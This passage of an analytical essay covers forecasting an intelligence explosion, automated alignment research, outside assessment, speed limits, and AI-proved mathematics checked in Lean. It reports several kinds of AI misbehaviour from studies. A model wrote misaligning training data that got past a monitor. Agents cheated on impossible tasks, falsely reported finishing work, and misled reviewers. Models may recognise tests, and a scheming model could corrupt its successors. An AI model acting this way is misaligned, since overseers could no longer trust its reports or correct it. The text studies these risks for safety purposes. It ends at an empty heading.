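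Li and colleagues calculate how long even an ideal observer would have to wait to tell whether improvements are arriving at a constant or an increasing rate. This observer sees every improvement the moment it happens and knows how often improvements arrived at the start. In their illustrative case, *r* = 1.39 and software efficiency initially doubles about every four and a half months. If each improvement adds 10%, then by their formula the observer needs about 29 improvements to keep the risk of error at 5%. That takes around 11 months on average, and efficiency has by then risen about 15-fold. The model's explosion comes at about 17 months.

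The remaining time stays hard to predict because, in the same model, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left. A forecast made a month before the explosion is therefore no more accurate, in percentage terms, than one made a year before. Real observers would do worse than the ideal one because they see occasional model releases and benchmark scores rather than every improvement, and they must estimate the starting rate from the same noisy record.

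## Alignment priorities under an intelligence explosion

Nobody can tell in advance whether the feedback loop will keep accelerating, so safety work has to be ready before anyone knows whether it is needed. People would watch for an intelligence explosion by measuring the speed of AI research, the returns to it and the time between generations of AI systems. For alignment, they would also want to compare the speed of safety work with that of capability work. At today's pace, they would have a few months to react, roughly the length of one training run, and this could shrink to weeks if new generations arrive faster. Power would go to the company furthest ahead, or to its AI system if that system was not aligned.

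The human check most likely to fail first is the review of a new model before it starts work on its successor. Many public safeguards apply too late to replace this review. President Trump's June 2026 order, for example, concerns evaluation before wider release, but a company can use a model for its own research before selling it to anyone.

Ord lists four ways in which a fast loop could become dangerous, and each makes a different alignment problem urgent.

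### Protective work falls behind

A fast loop may speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside the company, or society's ability to understand and respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that if technology moved ten times as fast while people thought and acted no faster, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

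AI would speed up safety research too, but probably less than capability research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why. Capability researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark and adjust the training. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model would cause serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely test this by giving it the chance. They have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how much those reveal.

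When protective work falls behind, errors pass from one model to the next, because a model can shape its successor by writing the successor's training data, grading its answers and building its tests. If researchers need four months to find a flaw and the company starts training the next model after three, the flaw may already be in the successor, even if nobody intended it. If each handover from one model to the next independently has a 95% chance of introducing no serious flaw, the chance that ten handovers in a row introduce none is only about 60%.

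That calculation assumes that nobody fixes flaws between generations, but companies do. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning, one of the problems it was studying, had decreased across its production models over time, and suggested that newer training environments were responsible. Errors can therefore shrink from one generation to the next if researchers have time to find them and change the training. Under this threat model, the most urgent work is on the models that already help with AI research, because their flaws can spread to the most successors.

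### Hidden aims

A single misaligned system might also deliberately corrupt all later systems. Bowkis and colleagues call an AI agent "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Ordinary flaws may become easier to find as tests improve, but a schemer would work against the tests and get better at this as its abilities grew. Its best opportunity to corrupt later systems might come when people ask it to help train its successor.

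*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) tested whether Claude could write training examples that would misalign a small research model and still pass an automated monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts. The researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided. Screening is only one of Anthropic's defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models. Claude was also following instructions, so the experiment is evidence that it can do this but doesn't show whether any model would do so unprompted. Still, a company that lets AI write training data cannot treat a clean screening result as proof that the data are safe.

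There is less evidence about inclination. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, so unnoticed test recognition would undermine many pieces of reassuring evidence at once.

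An intelligence explosion would make two kinds of alignment work more valuable. One is research on reading a model's internal computations, which depends less on the model behaving honestly during tests. The other is thoroughly examining the earliest model that does a large share of AI research, because a hidden aim in that model could spread to every later one.

### Jumps too large to learn from

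Much of what people know about AI safety comes from systems that misbehaved without doing irreparable damage. Anthropic's September assessment describes a recent example. The company's audits before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found, and it has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. If each release is a much larger step up than the last, the first model to expose a similar gap in testing may already be too powerful for people to survive the mistake.

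MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective compute in the first main stage of training grows more than tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold, the effective compute of two models released three months apart differs by a factor of about 1.8. If progress became ten times as fast and releases stayed three months apart, the factor would be about 316. Two such steps, taking six months, would multiply effective compute by about 100,000. That is the low end of their estimate for the whole advance from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took around four years.

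In an intelligence explosion, the alignment problem is to make methods developed on existing models work on far stronger ones, with abilities that no earlier model had. The available evidence covers fairly small steps. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that fixes developed on small models still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging, but all of these models were weaker than the AI that designed the fixes.

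Companies could reduce this danger by training and studying more models between one capability level and the next, without slowing average progress. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes limits on how much capability may increase per month and enforced pauses at set capability levels. Either would allow time to study intermediate systems.

### A leader with no close rival

Faster progress also turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. At today's rate, a company three months behind the leader has a little over half as much effective compute. At ten times the rate, it would have about a third of one percent as much. Ord expects this to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

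The related alignment problem is succeeding on the first critical try. At some point, a system may become able to take control. Tests on weaker systems cannot fully show what it will do, and if it turns against people, there may be no second attempt. Rivals with systems of similar strength might still contain it, but if the leader is far ahead, nobody else can correct its failure.

A large lead could also help, because a company that is far ahead has time to slow down and check its work. Whether it would do so depends on who runs it and what laws apply. Even if the company aligns the system with its own wishes, its leaders could use the system to take power for themselves, which may leave most people badly off. Of the four dangers, technical alignment research does the least to prevent this one.

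### Automating alignment research

Alignment research needs to speed up along with capability research, and the obvious way to do that is to give AI the same role in both. Bowkis and colleagues describe the usual plan. Many copies of one model, Agent *N*, work with human researchers to align its successor, Agent *N*+1. The team then estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys Agent *N*+1, which helps align Agent *N*+2, and people hand over more of the work each time.

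Researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators have tested parts of this plan. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This problem stands in for a future in which people supervise systems more intelligent than themselves. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers.

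Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the best ideas on a production-scale Claude model, it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, so the small gain may not reflect a basic limit of the method. The agents also looked for shortcuts. On a set of mathematics problems, for instance, they found that the most frequent answer was often right, which let them score well without solving the supervision problem.

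Chen and colleagues had teams of five Claude agents work on ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and obedience to instructions hidden in documents. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a test the agents had never seen.

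For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a way to address one of seven of these failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, against 20% for people, according to Anthropic's summary. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The cost difference is probably more important. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and each person was paid $150.

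The experiment closest to the plan used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 against 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index). Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, gave the model a score of 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version, which had full alignment training. However, Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Because the two models were so close in capability, the experiment supports the plan only for small steps between generations, and the steps might be larger in a fast loop.

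### What would have to be true for it to keep pace

Automated alignment research can keep up only if the first model in the chain is not scheming. Each model must also be able to do the research that the next one requires, so the differences between generations cannot be too large. And companies must give this work enough compute, even though they could use the same chips to improve capabilities.

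Alignment research also needs fast feedback. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. A 48-hour search with half-hour training runs allows dozens of attempts per agent. If each attempt took three days, the same number would take months. Alignment would still improve, but more slowly than capability.

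The hardest condition concerns work that nobody knows how to score. In every success so far, the agents had a score to improve. A benchmark for deception exists because people already know that models deceive. If a new kind of failure first appears in a more capable model, there is no benchmark for it, and an automated researcher has nothing to optimise. Deciding what to measure and how much a good score shows still depends largely on human judgement.

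### The objection that the plan relies on the systems in doubt

Asking an AI system whose alignment is uncertain to certify its successor is somewhat circular. If the first model is scheming, it can sabotage the research on which every later assessment depends. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no model ever schemes.

One argument about using AI for alignment research concerns tasks where people's judgement is systematically flawed. An AI system that learns from human approval will learn to produce research that looks right to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test", which lets the model being examined recognise that it is in a test. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors, but an overconfident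 safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

Combining the evidence is difficult too, even when every individual result is correct. Suppose ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a misaligned model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes them all useless, for example because the model recognises every one of them. The chance that all ten miss it is then about 5%, and a hundred more tests with the same flaw would not reduce it below 5%. AI researchers that are copies of the same model are especially likely to share blind spots.

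Current models give some reason to take this seriously. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of cases. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. The monitors caught these attempts, and none of the cheating affected the reported results. However, Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

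One answer to the circularity is to treat the AI researcher as untrusted. Chen and colleagues had monitors read all the code before it ran, and kept the final test data where the agents could not reach it. This works quite well when an independent test can show whether a method succeeded, which is a good reason to automate such work now. It helps much less with judging whether a new model is safe overall. Bowkis and colleagues see two options for that judgement. Researchers could train AI on tasks that people can check and learn to predict how well the training carries over to tasks they can't, or they could develop scalable oversight, a set of methods for judging work that people could not judge alone. Neither option is ready, so a company that let AI make the final safety judgement today would be relying on methods that don't yet work.

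### Thresholds and outside assessment

A company can decide in advance to take extra precautions once AI speeds up its research by a certain amount. Such a threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests this is difficult.

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked a large acceleration before full automation. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

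By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research. It publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

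METR concluded in November that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". An early warning is supposed to come before the danger, so a model can cross the threshold while the risk is still low. But METR published its judgement 16 weeks after 15 July, and training a new leading model takes about three months. By the time outsiders can say that a model has probably crossed a threshold, its successor may be finished. A company could avoid some of this delay by acting as soon as a crossing is plausible, rather than waiting for a conclusive estimate.

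Outside assessors also need access and the freedom to publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Later reviews of Anthropic varied greatly in depth. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions. In the later assessment of research speed, METR saw far more and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it could publish only part of its best evidence, so greater access has so far helped readers less than it has helped assessors.

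In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would go further. He wants companies to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. He also wants risk assessments each time a company starts to train a new leading model or to use it internally. These assessments fit this threat model much better than a check before sale does, because they cover the stage at which a model begins to influence its successor.

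### Speed limits and pauses

Amodei also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend this period well beyond that. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version.

In the growth models, a waiting period sets a minimum generation time. In Solomonoff's example, a minimum doubling time of three months allowed computer speed to rise 16-fold a year. A six-month minimum would allow only a fourfold rise. The waiting period works only if it also covers small improvements. Otherwise, a company could divide one large advance into many minor ones, none of which meets the definition of "significantly greater capabilities".

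The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its own model of AI progress to estimate how much time such measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates, which have wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
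| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

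In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can start with better methods. A two-week wait has a larger effect in the model because it applies to every round of the loop, while the six-week delay applies to only one.

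A six-week delay may erase much of Anthropic's lead while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous system. It could still reduce risk if Anthropic uses the time to fix flaws that the next model would otherwise inherit, so the fixes the company makes before January are a better measure of the delay's value than the number of weeks.

The larger disagreement is about how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland expects that reducing the risk that far would take many years of slower development. Since American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, he concludes that such a long slowdown probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible,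 try to negotiate, and resume only if the talks failed, going as slowly as the race allowed. He prefers domestic rules that limit the compute companies use for AI research over rules that depend on deciding whether each model is safe enough, which he expects to involve contested judgement calls.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. The objection seems fair, because much of the plan for automated alignment research is untested. Waiting periods of a few months may be enough if the unsolved parts turn out to be easy, but if they are as hard as Bowkis and colleagues think, a few months will mostly let companies fix the failures they already know about.

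### Problems besides misalignment

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment. On that view, humanity permanently loses control if alignment fails, and aligned AI solves the remaining problems if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's, and argue that once the two are comparable, a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years.

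An intelligence explosion would create many problems even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. New weapons might become available to many people. A small group in control of superintelligence could seize power. Governments would have to decide what rights digital minds should have, if any, and who may claim resources in space. They would also have to make these decisions very quickly. If events moved at ten times the historical pace, for example, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days.

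Aligned superintelligence could help with some of these problems, so MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which ones can wait for it. A problem cannot wait if it arrives before aligned superintelligence does, as new biological weapons might, or if the opportunity to solve it closes early. For example, an agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up with most of it. Some institutions also change so slowly that reform has to begin years before anyone needs the result.

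Supporters of putting alignment first can reply that a misaligned superintelligence would undo any progress on the other problems. This is a strong reason to give alignment a large share of the effort, but it does not justify postponing the rest. Some of the preparations that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, such as spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, take years and need few of the people who work on alignment. These preparations would also reduce the danger that Ord sees in a leader with no close rival.

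## The incomprehensibility horizon: what people could no longer predict, explain or check

Unlike an intelligence explosion, the incomprehensibility horizon is defined by what people can still follow rather than by how fast AI improves. People could reach it even if AI never improved itself, since a system that stayed at the same level for ten years could still produce work that nobody understands.

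### Vinge's argument and its strong form

Vinge based his case on a comparison with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests every change in the real world. People can imagine the results of an action before they take it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that machines that could do this much faster still would make the world as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. He thought people would be about as unable to predict that world as a chimpanzee would be to predict a stock exchange. He wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the first such machine.

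In Vernor Vinge's terms, a "weakly superhuman" mind thinks like a person but much faster, while a "strongly superhuman" one is of a different kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. With enough time, people could in principle retrace the reasoning of a mind that was merely fast. Extra time would not be enough if a strongly superhuman mind differed from theirs as a human mind differs from a dog's.

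Vinge still thought some of the future could be predicted. He forecast that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows and could copy and merge parts of themselves. Clark's lecture to the IMF has the same tension, since it is titled "Inside the Event Horizon" but consists mostly of forecasts.

The strong form of the argument holds that only an equally intelligent mind could predict a superhuman one, so people could not. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess at its level.

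### What a chess spectator can predict

The claim about moves is roughly right. A spectator who could always name Deep Blue's next move could play those moves herself and be just as strong. But some moves are obvious, and anyone with a copy of a program can often find out its next move by running it.

But it doesn't follow that the spectator knows nothing about the future of the game, because she can predict who will win. Chess players have ratings, and the standard formula gives the stronger player an expected score of

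E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where *D* is the difference in ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 400 points, the expected score is 0.91. With 800 points, it is 0.99. As the program gets stronger, its moves become harder to predict and the result becomes easier.

This forecast depends on knowing that the program is playing to win. Suppose that it is equally good at losing on purpose and that no game ends in a draw. If the spectator knows that it is playing to win and leads by 800 rating points, she can be 99% sure of the result. If it is equally likely to be playing to lose, she can be only 50% sure, even though she knows its skill exactly. Even a 10% chance that it is playing to lose lowers her confidence to 89%, slightly below what it would be if the program were certainly playing to win but led by only 400 points. An unknown goal therefore limits her ability to predict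 more than superior skill does.

Chess is an easy case for predicting an outcome without predicting the moves. Even there, a spectator who can predict that White will win can't predict which pieces will still be on the board, so her forecast doesn't help if she cares about a particular knight. Likewise, people care about many things that an AI system's goal might leave out, and they can't predict what will happen to those things just from knowing that the system will achieve its goal. Skill also matters less when luck decides the outcome or no good move exists. Chess programs have ratings because they have played thousands of games against known opponents, but nobody has a rating for how well a new AI system would persuade a parliament.

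Vinge wrote that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". The chess argument suggests that people can still foresee some outcomes wherever they know both what a system is trying to achieve and how good it is at it.

### Three abilities that can fail separately

"Incomprehensible" can mean that people cannot predict what a system will do, cannot explain why its result holds, or cannot check whether the result is correct. Everyday cases show that people can lack any one of these abilities and still have the other two.

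| What fails | Example | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | An earthquake | Explain afterwards why the fault slipped, and check the explanation against instruments |
| Explanation | A sealed machine that finds the factors of huge numbers | Multiply the factors to check them, and predict that the next answer will also be right |
| Checking | A familiar adviser's plan for a pension due in thirty years | Predict the advice and explain the reasoning, without knowing whether it will turn out well |

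Mathematics in 2026 is a good test of how much people's abilities to predict, explain and check AI's work can diverge, because AI solved so many famous problems and computers can check proofs. It is also a favorable case, since checking is much harder in most other fields.

### Results that people can check but not yet explain

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expected that mathematicians would probably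 need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves and would not be satisfied until they had.

The backlog was already long, because OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results on 6 October, some with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years. On her first evening with the paper, she found it "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. To get a clear version of one central claim, she asked OpenAI's Astra model, which pieced it together from passages all over the paper.

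Her messages describe two obstacles to understanding the paper. It cited irrelevant work and skipped over known objections, which a better writer could fix. It also relied on a strange new recursive construction that she compared to the work of aliens. Only the second obstacle relates to Vinge's horizon, and on a first reading it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from each.

### An AI proof that experts explained

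The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows that explanation can sometimes catch up quickly. In the late 2000s, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. They turned this into a question about polynomials whose inputs are each 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1.

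The "influence" of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. The startup Physical Superintelligence, in PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), gives the example

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only in the half of cases where x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that, however many bits there are, at least one bit has an influence no smaller than a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the variance of the polynomial's values and *d* is its degree, the largest number of bits it multiplies together.

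If that is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one. The quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, with a degree of at most twice the number of looks. The ordinary computer reads an influential bit, then reads an influential bit of the polynomial that remains, and repeats this until the polynomial is nearly constant. For most inputs, this gives a rough estimate of the quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" without exponentially many looks.

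PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean verified it. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then studied the proof. Their exposition, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), is dated one day after PSI's announcement. It presents the argument in four main steps, connects each to earlier human research, and uses weaker numerical bounds to make the ideas clearer. Blanc and colleagues used Anthropic's public models, so they had some AI help in understanding the proof.

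Aaronson had not yet understood the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), he said that he believed the proof because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone through it, and that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

### Explanations that failed the check

People thought they had a proof of the same conjecture once before. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein circulated one in 2019, but Paata Ivanishvili then found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma. Keller and Klein retracted their paper, according to an update to Aaronson's blog post about the proof, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. The conjecture was true, but their proof had not given people a sound reason to believe it.

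Something similar happened on a much larger scale with the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In 2026, staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into Lean in 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, plus many small slips such as errors in tables.

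The most substantial problem was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the key steps in the classification. Cook writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true, and Axiom's team proved it another way. Mathematicians could explain the strategy of the classification long before anyone had checked every step. In this case, AI made human work more trustworthy, though the resulting proof would take a person about six working years to read at one line a second.

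### Surprises that experts did not foresee

Experts were also poor at predicting the answers. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^ω steps at best, and researchers had been trying to find ω since the late 1960s. The school method takes about *n*^3 steps, and Volker Strassen found one that takes about *n*^2.81. Many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that ω was 2. OpenAI proved in October that ω is at most 9/4, and in November that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the method than by the number. He had never expected proving that ω is above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

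The timing also surprised people. The night before the news about the Riemann hypothesis, someone at dinner asked Aaronson whether AI would still need several more years to prove it, and he warned against being sure of such things. By then, a partial result had already come close to many of the same consequences. Anyone who had watched AI's record that autumn could reasonably expect AI to solve other famous problems but could not say which ones or how, much as a chess spectator can have a fairly clear view of who will win and very little idea of the moves.

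### What Lean guarantees

Lean has a central program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the rules of logic. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone can read it, so people can rely on 43 million lines that nobody will read from start to finish.

Lean's guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove the twin prime conjecture, which holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, but writes "differ by at most 2". Each prime then forms a pair with itself, so the statement follows from the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would rightly accept the proof, but the conjecture would still be unproven.

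People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually far shorter than the proof but can be intricate. The classification theorem refers to sixteen infinite families of groups "of Lie type" and 26 exceptional groups, and a mistake in defining any of them would change what the proof establishes.

Lean's kernel might also contain errors. Aaronson notes that past bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining weaknesses to prove something false. He saw no sign of this in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By 20 November, people had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but had not needed to retract any that had one. This good record comes from systems that were looking for real proofs, and a system trying to deceive the checker would be a harder test of the kernel.

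Even when a flawless certificate shows that a theorem is true, people can misunderstand what it rules out. After the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson pointed out that the theorem excludes only one kind of quantum speed-up, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. It does not affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers.

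Most questions have no formal statement to check. For example, nobody can write in Lean, a proof assistant, that a medicine is worth its side effects or that a tax reform is fair.

### A conference that tests for understanding

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has had to decide how much human understanding a paper needs. Its committee observed that AI makes it much easier to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem, its field or the reasons for studying it. A paper produced this way may be correct, but its authors probably couldn't answer questions about it or say what researchers should try next.

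For its 2027 meeting, STOC therefore introduced several experimental rules:

- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- All submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
- Authors must supply a video in which at least one of them explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but must disclose how.

The video is the most unusual of these. STOC's instructions call for a talk of 20 to 30 minutes that reflects the authors' own understanding. AI may help with the slides, but an author has to speak. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering the paper's technical merits, so the conference can reject a correct and important theorem because no author can explain it.

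This rule makes sense for a conference, where people meet to learn from one another, but it would be a strange way to decide which theorems are true. It is also a fairly weak test, because authors can rehearse a recorded talk and nobody can interrupt it with a question.

The committee was worried because it expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 at each of the 2025 and 2026 meetings. STOC lists 1,665 for that year. If each came with a 20-minute video, watching every video once would take 555 hours. The rules do not require reviewers to watch the videos, and for most papers they probably won't.

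### AI's competence is getting harder to measure

The chess spectator can predict who will win because she knows how strong the players are. Our knowledge of how strong AI is at research is becoming less reliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

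METR's time horizon, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take people, has long been the standard measure. METR (2026) stressed in January that a horizon of five hours at 50% reliability does not mean that the model can work alone for five hours, because AI is usually much faster than people at the tasks it can solve. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

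The range is so wide because strong models fail very few of the test tasks. If a model fails only three of 100 tasks, the estimate of the task length at which its success rate drops to 50% depends largely on those three, and a flaw in one of them can shift the estimate a lot. METR (2026) reported in March that as models mastered more of its tasks, its results depended more on how analysts processed the data. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but changed those of older models less.

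METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive, and open-ended work needs a human judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

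On these tasks, the judges could still see the flaws, so the trouble is not that the models are too clever for them. It will get worse if the models improve, because a judge who disagrees with a weaker model is probably right, but when the two are equally good, their disagreement is little evidence of which one made the mistake.

Different measures of AI's abilities also give very different results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google reported about AI's performance on their internal work. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A model with an estimated time horizon of 33 hours would therefore have a horizon of only about one hour on real work at OpenAI. Naam concludes that the influential forecasts are far too high. Another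 reading is that tidy test tasks and messy office work require different abilities, and no single number describes both. Either way, people trying to predict what AI will do next year cannot simply look up how good it is today.

### A moment, a gradient or a property of the observer

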